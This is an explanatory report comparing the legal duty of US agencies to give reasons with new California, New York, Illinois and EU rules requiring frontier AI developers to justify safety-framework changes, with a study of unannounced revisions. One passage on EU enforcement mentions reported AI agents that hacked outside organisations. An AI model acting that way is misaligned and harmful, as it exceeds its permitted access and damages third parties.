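# Requiring Private AI Developers to Give Reasons as Government Agencies Must

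## What a duty to give reasons requires of a government agency

A duty to give reasons is a legal obligation to state the grounds for a decision to someone entitled to hear them. Federal agencies in the United States generally have this duty when they make, amend or cancel a rule, and a court can undo the decision if the reasons are inadequate. Private companies ordinarily have no such duty. Legislators have begun to narrow that difference for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies publish, and often revise, safety frameworks, which are their policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from their models. Whether a duty built for agencies could work for these companies depends on what the agency duty consists of, most of which can be seen in a dispute over seatbelts.

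### The cancelled seatbelt rule

In 1977 the U.S. Department of Transportation required carmakers to fit passive restraints, devices that protect people in a crash without any action on their part. Carmakers could choose between airbags and seatbelts that fasten automatically. The department's safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. NHTSA cancelled the rule in 1981, before it took effect and while the car industry was in difficulty. Insurers sued, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983).

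NHTSA did have a reason. In 1977 it had assumed that carmakers would put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 they planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and drivers could detach most of those belts and leave them detached. The agency concluded that it could no longer predict a significant rise in belt use, and that a requirement costing about $1 billion was therefore unreasonable.

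All nine justices found a gap in this reasoning. If detachable belts did not work, the obvious response was to stop accepting them and require airbags, which NHTSA still considered effective. The agency may have had grounds for rejecting that option, but not one sentence of its published statement discussed it. In court, the rule's opponents offered reasons, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the risk of a public backlash, but the justices refused to consider them because NHTSA had never given them as its own. NHTSA had also grouped non-detachable belts with the hated "ignition interlock", which stopped a car from starting until the driver buckled up. Yet it had accepted one non-detachable belt as safe in 1978.

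The Court split five to four on the detachable belts. Surveys showed that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the cars had interlocks and their buyers were not typical, and the majority left that judgment to the experts. But the majority objected that weak evidence of a rise in use did not show that use would stay flat, and that NHTSA had ignored a plain difference between the two kinds of belt. An automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until somebody detaches it again, so inertia would favour its use. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the other four, thought the explanation "by no means a model" but adequate. The same few pages of reasoning satisfied four justices but not the other five, which suggests that this kind of review is not a fixed test.

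The Court sent the matter back for NHTSA to reconsider, without restoring the rule. The Secretary of Transportation then adopted a new passive-restraint requirement. The U.S. Department of Justice later told the Court that this requirement had a four-year phase-in starting in September 1986.

### The six parts

The insurers needed six things to win: a trigger for the duty to give reasons, factors the agency was required to consider, a record, a statement of reasons, a reviewer with a standard of review, and a remedy.

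A trigger is the event that brings the duty into play, which here was the cancellation of a rule. The carmakers argued that courts should treat cancelling a rule like never having made one, a choice they barely review. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Congress had provided for review of orders "establishing, amending, or revoking" a safety standard, and because courts presume that following a settled rule best serves the law's purposes. An agency that withdraws a rule must therefore explain more than an agency that never made one.

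Required considerations are the factors that a statute tells the decision-maker to weigh. For car safety, they included the available safety data, whether a standard was reasonable and practicable, and how far it would reduce deaths and injuries. Without such factors, a reviewer has no standard for judging the reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how federal agencies act, exempts decisions from judicial review when the law commits them to an agency's discretion. In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court confined that exemption to the rare statutes so broad that there is "no law to apply". The case concerned a six-lane highway through a city park in Memphis. Congress had allowed federal money for roads through parks only if no "feasible and prudent" alternative existed, and the government argued that "prudent" let the Secretary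 of Transportation balance parkland against cost and disruption as he saw fit. The Court answered that the statute would not protect parks if cost counted as much as preserving them, because building through a park is nearly always cheaper when the public already owns the land and nobody lives there.

The record is the body of documents and evidence that the decision-maker had when it decided. The Secretary approved the Memphis highway without saying why, and his lawyers later defended the choice with sworn statements written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected these as rationalisations after the fact and ordered review on the full record that the Secretary had at the time. The Act requires courts to review "the whole record". If officials made no findings at the time of the decision, the Court said, a judge may make them testify about it. If they did, a challenger must first make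 a strong showing of bad faith, so officials who write their reasons down early have some protection from questioning.

A statement of reasons is the decision-maker's own explanation of its decision. For most rules, the Administrative Procedure Act requires a concise general statement of basis and purpose. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. The Commission, which regulates securities markets, had stopped the managers of a utility holding company from profiting on shares they bought while it was considering the company's reorganisation. It relied on court precedents about trustees, but those precedents did not support such a restriction. Before the Supreme Court, it argued instead from its long experience of how managers can influence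 a reorganisation. That might have been a good reason, but the Commission had not based its order on it, so the Court did not uphold the order. A court that supplies a better reason makes a policy judgment that Congress assigned to the agency. The rule applies only to agencies. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) observes that courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and affirm lower courts that gave the wrong reasons.

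A reviewer judges the reasons, and the standard of review sets how good they must be for the decision to stand. Courts presume that they may review agency action, and in *Overton Park* the Supreme Court required "clear and convincing evidence" that Congress meant otherwise. The usual standard is in section 706 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, under which a court must strike down action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". Under *State Farm*, an agency fails this standard if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, offers an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or offers one too implausible to pass as a difference of expert opinion. Otherwise courts show deference, which means that they must not substitute their judgment for the agency's and will forgive poor drafting if they can follow the agency's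 reasoning.

The remedy for inadequate reasons comes from section 706, which directs courts to "set aside" the decision. Courts have long taken this to mean vacatur, which nullifies the decision for everyone, and they usually also remand the question to the agency. Sometimes they remand without vacating, and the decision stays in force while the agency repairs its explanation. A court can also suspend a decision while the case is pending. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) estimates that federal courts have probably vacated tens of thousands of agency actions, yet the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Act permits vacatur. The Justice Department maintains that relief should reach only the parties to the lawsuit, and according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* the administration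 has asked the Supreme Court to take up the question. That limit would most hurt the people whom a rule protects. A court can shield one bank from a banking regulation, but the insurers in *State Farm* wanted a rule that bound carmakers, and an order confined to the insurers would have given them nothing.

### When an agency changes its mind

Agencies may change policy, and a new government often wants them to. In *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much extra explanation a change requires. The Federal Communications Commission had for years tolerated a single, passing swearword on live television, but it stopped in 2004. A lower court had required it to show why its old reasons no longer held and why the new policy was at least as good. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, required less. An agency must show that it knows it is changing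 position and must have good reasons for the new policy, but it need not convince a court that they are better than the old ones.

An agency must explain a change of policy in more detail when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the earlier ones, or when people have come to rely heavily on the old policy. The Supreme Court repeated the main points in 2025, in a case about e-cigarette approvals. Under *Fox*, courts are also lenient when an agency lacks evidence that nobody can get. No one can run a controlled trial that exposes children to swearing, so the Commission could reason from the fact that children copy what they hear. NHTSA, by contrast, could have collected data on seatbelt use.

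The European Union's institutions have a similar duty under Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires legal acts to "state the reasons on which they are based".

### Facts, consultation and correctness

Giving reasons is different from related obligations that are easily confused with it, such as disclosing facts. NHTSA put its usage surveys and cost estimates on the record, but a reader could have studied all of them without learning why the agency passed over airbags.

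Consultation also differs from giving reasons, because it lets outsiders speak before a decision, whereas an agency giving reasons explains afterwards what its decision rested on. NHTSA took written comments and held public hearings before cancelling the rule, and it still lost in court. American law does connect the two by requiring an agency to consider and answer the significant comments it receives, as Ascher and Lewis explain in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*.

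The duty also does not require an agency to be right. After the 1943 decision, the Securities and Exchange Commission reconsidered the managers' shares and reached the same result, this time with a better explanation based on the purposes of the statute and its own experience. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new decision in 1947, and the managers lost their profit.

### What reasons are supposed to achieve

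Why insist on them, then? Deeks, in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), lists three benefits that public reasons can bring: better decisions, fewer abuses of authority, and closer fidelity to the law. The argument about quality is that an official who has to write out the path from evidence to conclusion may notice a missing step, such as an airbag. The argument about restraint is that some motives do not survive being written down. (Deeks thinks that reasons given in secret keep part of this effect.)

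Accountability depends on reasons because the people a rule affects cannot assess it, and a court cannot review it, without knowing what it rests on. Legitimacy concerns who may exercise power. NHTSA's unelected staff decide for the public because Congress delegated the task to them for stated purposes, and their reasons are the evidence that they used the power for those purposes. In *State Farm* the Supreme Court repeated an older warning that expertise "can become a monster" without strict requirements.

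The duty also has drawbacks. Justice Black, dissenting in the 1943 *Chenery* decision, complained that the Court was sending the case back merely so that the Commission could use more words, and that demands for detailed findings would sink agencies in "a quagmire of minutiae". The Commission did later rewrite its opinion and keep its order, which gives his complaint some support. After the seatbelt case, however, the agency adopted a passive-restraint rule again. Two cases are too few to show how often having to give reasons changes a decision, but they show that both outcomes happen.

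### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

Starting in 2023, frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind began to publish safety frameworks, at first without any law requiring it. A typical framework lists capabilities that could lead to mass harm, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack. It describes how the developer will test its models for these capabilities and sets thresholds at which the developer promises stronger safeguards, such as tighter security against theft of the model or limits on its release.

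A framework change is any revision that alters what the developer commits to do, such as raising a threshold, dropping a test or adding a safeguard. California now requires large developers to publish a justification for material changes. Unlike NHTSA's seatbelt rule, which bound carmakers, a safety framework sets limits on the company that wrote it.

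## The laws that already make AI developers explain framework changes

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring large AI developers to publish a reason when they materially change their safety frameworks. The European Union has a similar rule in a voluntary code of practice. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the EU gained its enforcement powers that August. New York's law starts in January 2027, and the framework duties in Illinois start a year later.

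### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, sorts developers by computing power and revenue. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained one or started to. The framework duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded company with little revenue could therefore train a very large model without being subject to those duties.

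A large frontier developer must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, security against theft of unreleased models, and how the company revises the framework. SB 53 sets no minimum for any of them. The company chooses its own commitments, and the state can penalise it for breaking them.

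California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". The company can therefore explain a change after making it, whereas an agency has to give its reasons when it decides. In principle, a company could loosen a safeguard, release a model under the looser terms and explain the change some weeks later, although it would have to publish a summary of the model's risk assessments by the day of release.

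SB 53 does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so the developer makes the first judgment about whether it owes an explanation. The law requires a developer to publish how it decides when a *model* has changed enough to need a new report, but it requires no such test for the framework. One sensible reading is that a change is material if it could affect how the company assesses or limits catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. On this reading, raising a bioweapons threshold would be material and correcting a typo would not, but lawyers could disagree about replacing "we will" with "we aim to".

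SB 53 also doesn't specify what a justification must contain. If a developer dropped a safety measure and published an explanation that ignored the obvious alternative, as NHTSA ignored airbags, the explanation would probably satisfy SB 53 as long as nothing in it was false.

Falsehood is the only defect in the reasons themselves that SB 53 addresses. No frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that dropped a test to keep up with a rival, but wrote that new research had made the test unnecessary, would risk violating this ban. To enforce the ban, someone would have to find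 out the real reason. SB 53 makes that a little easier by protecting employees who work on the most serious safety risks when they report violations to the state Attorney General.

Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, so the insurers who challenged NHTSA could not have brought a similar case. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer. SB 53 also does not provide for an order restoring the old framework, so a developer that failed to justify a change could pay the penalty, publish a justification and keep the change.

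### The compliance document and the famous policy

The duty applies to the "frontier AI framework", which SB 53 defines as documented technical and organisational protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. Journalists and researchers usually discuss the companies' voluntary policies, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Both companies now also keep separate documents for legal compliance, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

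If the statute governs only the compliance document, a company can rewrite its famous policy without having to justify the change under the statute, unless the rewrite also changes the compliance document. Companies have an understandable reason to keep the two documents separate, because California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. A careful lawyer would therefore keep experimental or ambitious promises out of the framework. As a result, companies may be most free to withdraw the promises the public knows best.

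The Attorney General could contest this reading. The statute defines a framework by its contents, not its title. The legislature's findings also use "frontier AI frameworks" for the policies that major developers had already published voluntarily, so the legislature evidently had those policies in mind. But the operative clause requires only "a" framework that applies to the company's frontier models and covers the ten subjects, and a complete compliance document does both. The companies seem to have the better argument on the wording. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to anything they claim about their management of catastrophic risk, in any document.

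### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, copies California's sentence on material modifications almost word for word and also leaves the term undefined. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), asks for somewhat fuller frameworks. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten subjects, where California asks how it "approaches" them. A more detailed framework contains more commitments, so the developer has less room to change its practice without changing the text. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Attorney General brings cases under the Act, which creates no right for private parties to sue.

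New York differs more from California in giving a regulator power to write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and that they give the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement authority. An office within the department may adopt rules to implement the Act and may consider further publication duties, including requiring developers to send it their frameworks. It could probably use this power to define "material modification" or to list what a justification must address. Nobody in California has an equivalent power over justifications.

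Illinois's law, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same 30-day justification rule as California and the same penalties as New York. It also requires a large developer to hire a third party each year to check its compliance with the whole section containing the justification rule. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.

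The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Its report must state whether the developer substantially complied, and describe any material deviation together with the developer's rationale. To do this properly, an auditor would have to decide for itself which framework changes were material. In the other two states, no outsider has to do that unless the Attorney General investigates. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. However, the auditor checks only compliance, so a thin justification published on time would satisfy it.

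The federal government may still challenge these laws. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nonetheless finds signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples.

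### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate those risks. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Companies usually show that they comply by signing and following a code of practice, though they may decline to sign and demonstrate compliance by other means. Independent experts drafted the relevant part of the code, published as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

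Signatories commit to a "Safety and Security Framework". For "any update" of it, they must include a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and a date. Even a trivial edit needs an entry, so there is no dispute over whether a change is material. Signatories must also describe what changed, whereas the American statutes require only the reason. They must then give the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, unredacted access to the updated framework within five business days of approving it internally.

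The Code also sets a standard against which a reviewer could measure a change. Signatories must keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art" and appropriate to the risks of their models. They must reassess it every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason, such as a serious incident, to think that it no longer works. A developer that weakened a safeguard would therefore have to explain how the result was still state-of-the-art. The standard is soft, because the Code defines the state of the art as going beyond "best practice", and best practice as whatever providers of these models accept as best at the time. If all the leading companies relaxed the same safeguard, the standard might drop too.

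Measure 10.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management and give this information to the AI Office on request. This comes closer to an agency's record than anything in the American statutes. But a company need not keep the material in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks, which makes it harder to tell documents that shaped a decision from those that somebody chose afterwards. For much the same reason, the Supreme Court in *Overton Park* rejected explanations written for the lawsuit.

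The public has weaker access than in California. Signatories publish only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The AI Office might read a full changelog that the company never publishes.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the office can request information, request access to a model to test it, require measures that reduce risk, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers enforce the AI Act, not the Code itself, so to punish a missing changelog, the office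 would probably have to show that the company had failed in its duty under the Act to manage systemic risk.

The Commission says it prefers to start with technical "compliance dialogues" with companies and use its formal powers only when dialogue is not enough. The AI Office soon used those powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. The office has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers.

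In October the Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked to AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the same report, states that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, and that its questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). None of the reported questions concerned a framework change.

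By early December 2026, no enforcement action or formal complaint about an unexplained framework change had become public in California or the EU. This is weak evidence that developers have explained their changes well, because California's duty was less than a year old and only one official could enforce it, and regulators in Brussels can settle a problem through a compliance dialogue without announcing it. Developers' published accounts of their changes are better evidence of how well they have explained them.

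### The laws against the six parts

The table compares each law with the six parts of the agency duty, as they apply to a framework change. "Partly" means that the law has a provision that does some of what that part requires.

| Part | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Partly: "material modification", undefined | Partly: same words, but a regulator could define them | Partly: same words, undefined | Yes: any update |
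| Required considerations | No | No, unless the regulator adds some | No | Partly: the framework must stay state-of-the-art and fit the risks |
| Record | No: only unredacted copies of redacted documents, for five years | No: same as California | Partly: an auditor sees internal materials | Partly: key decisions, available to the AI Office on request |
| Statement of reasons | Yes: public, within 30 days | Yes: public, within 30 days | Yes: public, within 30 days | Yes: changelog for the AI Office, with a public summary only where necessary |
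| Reviewer and standard of review | Partly: Attorney General and court, with no test for weak reasons | Partly: same, plus a regulator | Partly: same as California, plus a yearly compliance audit | Partly: AI Office, with no stated test for weak reasons |
| Remedy | Partly: up to $1 million, and the change stands | Partly: up to $1 million, then $3 million, and the change stands | Partly: same as New York | Partly: large fines and orders to reduce risk, but no power to annul the change itself |

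## What developers' explanations have said and left out

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version that dropped the policy's best-known promise, and published a long explanation. Critics and researchers have since examined both the reasons Anthropic gave and the changes it did not mention.

### The pause commitment

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels and tied each level to what a model could do. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a capability before the required safeguards were ready. A later version described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that version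 3.0 no longer contains that language.

Version 3.0 keeps Anthropic's existing ASL-3 safeguards. For more dangerous future models, it separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends to the whole industry, and the toughest safeguards appear only among the recommendations. Anthropic also promised a new Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public but non-binding goals, and new Risk Reports, which assess its models every three to six months. Outsiders will review the Risk Reports in some circumstances.

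### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the post announcing the change. A fourth is in the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) itself. As premises, they run as follows:

1. The capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Claude models pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that it is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models arrive before such trials finish.
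2. Governments have moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped to coordinate with them by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, but policy has shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.
3. No single company can achieve some of the safeguards. The research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.
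4. A lone pause could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic concluded that it should commit only to what it can achieve whatever its rivals do, and argue that the rest should be rules for everyone.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Without it, the other three would support a long pause just as well, since a company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous, cannot fully secure it and cannot expect help from governments has good reason to stop. The premise is also a prediction. Anthropic conceded in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. A court might accept such a prediction from an agency, because under *Fox* courts are lenient about evidence that nobody can get.

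A more awkward gap in the explanation is that it omits an obvious alternative. As Williams and Freund point out, a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. Anthropic could therefore have kept the pause commitment and relied on the footnote if the feared situation arose. It did not discuss this option in its post or in the policy's introduction, where it described the old commitments as applying "without regard to" what other developers did. It did consider defining the higher safety levels so that compliance would be easy, but rejected that as contrary to the policy's spirit. NHTSA lost the seatbelt case for passing over an obvious alternative in much the same way.

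### A broken promise?

Williams and Freund, writing on the website of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a pause commitment would have hurt the company's reputation and an actual pause would have been a credible warning. Few people would react as strongly to a Risk Report in which Anthropic called the risk too high and released the model anyway. They also worried that other companies would follow Anthropic's retreat without adopting the new reports, and that Anthropic would largely be assessing itself. They added that if the problem really is collective action, the company should campaign harder for regulation.

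They still ended up more positive than they began. They argued that a promise a company will not keep is worse than an honest account of its limits. They valued the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and they noted that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard. They also answered the question about the footnote. Relying on it, they said, would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. That is a good reason, but under the *Chenery* rule an agency could not defend its decision with a reason supplied by a sympathetic outsider.

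In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026), the blogger thezvi argued that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon", but thanked the company for admitting it in advance. On this view, Anthropic could owe something for having made the promise even if its decision was right. The post quotes another critic, Oliver Habryka, who recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. It also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who charged that Anthropic had used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones.

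Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the change was a U-turn. Drake Thomas, an employee who supported the new version, wrote that the early text and many staff statements had presented a "much more ironclad view of these commitments", and that this reflected poor judgement. He accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment but questioned whether it had weakened regulation at all.

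Under *Fox*, this kind of reliance would have required an agency to explain itself in more detail. In its post, Anthropic called the policy a "living document", which was true of every version, but did not discuss who had relied on the old commitments or what they had lost.

### Counting silent changes

That argument concerned a change that Anthropic had announced. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how many changes developers make without saying so. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, gathered the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and whatever each company had published about its revisions. Seven had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, one commitment at a time, which produced 710 coded instances.

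A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who was involved, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. Replacing "we will" with "we aim to" was therefore material, while rewording a promise at the same strength was not.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change was announced. If the account named the commitment or its general topic but not how it had changed, the change was partially announced. If the account did not identify even the topic, the change was silent. Zhu then calculated two rates:

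Strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Four of the twelve pairs came from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and Zhu found no account of any of those revisions. The rates cover the other eight pairs, which contained 392 material changes. Of these, 252 (64%) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient reading. The two readings differ on 134 changes, where the developer mentioned the topic but didn't say what had changed.

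| New version | Words in the account | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | 4,710 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 14,274 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI 2 | 1,971 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 863 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 358 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 2 | 1,353 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2026 | 291 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
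| Naver 2.0 | 2,139 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Length did little to make explanations more complete. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to 14,274 words, far more than the announcement post alone, yet it did not address 58 of 86 material changes on the strict reading, or 27 on the lenient one. For example, Anthropic never mentioned that it had stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Omissions fell more clearly with the number of separate items developers listed (a rank correlation of −0.58) than with length (−0.24), although eight revisions are too few to make either figure precise.

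Even the strict reading is fairly generous. The old policy contained a promise to delete a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in some circumstances. Zhu counted its removal as announced because Anthropic had said it was retreating from hard unilateral commitments in general, though readers could not have learned from the post that the promise had ever existed.

Anthropic also fell short of its own standard. In version 3.0, it promised to record the differences from the previous version in the policy's changelog, but the entry for version 3.0 calls the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the post. Anthropic's version history has redlines (copies with every edit marked) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, but Anthropic could have provided a readable list of the changes.

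Anthropic had already weakened the pause commitment itself, with less candour. In 2023 it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it allowed itself to use interim measures if it could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately. Zhu coded this as a silent weakening. In the changelog for that version, Anthropic wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

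### Two changes that readers could easily miss

Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. One level concerns models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached this level if it had accelerated AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020–2024, or if it could do so. Version 3.0, from September 2025, dropped the "2x" example and replaced the dates with "historical rates". It also required that the model had been used to accelerate progress substantially, so being able to do so was no longer enough.

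This wording matters because, under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model that reaches no critical level counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release. The vaguer the level, the more room the company has to decide that a model has not reached it. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu coded the change as partially announced because Flynn, King and Dragan had named the topic but had not said what happened to this threshold.

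The coding is open to some dispute. Under Zhu's own rules, dropping an example introduced by "e.g." is not material if the underlying rule stays the same, so only the new baseline and the removal of the word "can" support calling the change material. The new baseline may not be looser, because AI progress may have been slower before 2020. But the new definition no longer gives outsiders a figure to check.

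OpenAI's omission is simpler. Footnote 6 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new models that the company makes by distilling an existing model (training a smaller one to imitate it), fine-tuning it (training it further) or quantising it (compressing it). If OpenAI has already found that the original does not cross its "High" danger threshold, the new model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have grown significantly.

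The change log at the back lists twelve "key changes", including some unflattering ones, such as giving lower priority to safety drills. None of the twelve covers footnote 6, and Zhu coded the footnote as a silent weakening. OpenAI could probably have defended it in a sentence for compressed models, because a compressed copy of a harmless model is usually harmless too. Fine-tuned models are a harder case, since further training can add abilities, and a company that presumes it hasn't may not check. Because the log left the footnote out, OpenAI never had to make either argument.

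### Which way the changes went

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the developer had weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, and leaving them out lowers the share to 70%. The developers also added 173 entirely new commitments. With those included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes.

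Developers explained weakened commitments less clearly than strengthened ones. On the strict reading, they were silent about 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions, though four of the eight contained four or fewer strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings. Developers therefore raised the topic of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to say whether it had become weaker or stronger. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, and suggests that changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures.

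The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before California's duty to justify changes took effect on 1 January 2026, and 67% in the five after it. Zhu acknowledges that this is poor evidence of the law's effect. Meta, Microsoft and the Korean company Naver appear only in the later group, and the duty may not apply to the voluntary policies that Zhu mostly studied. The comparison also leaves out xAI, which made 44 material changes in June 2026 for which Zhu could find no explanation. Zhu does not allege a violation, since xAI owed a justification only if it met the statute's thresholds and the document it changed was its statutory framework.

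### How far to trust the figures

Zhu worked alone, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Claude models, made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study, helped with the first round of coding. Language models performed every reliability check, so no second person has coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty instances and agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a developer had announced a change was 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

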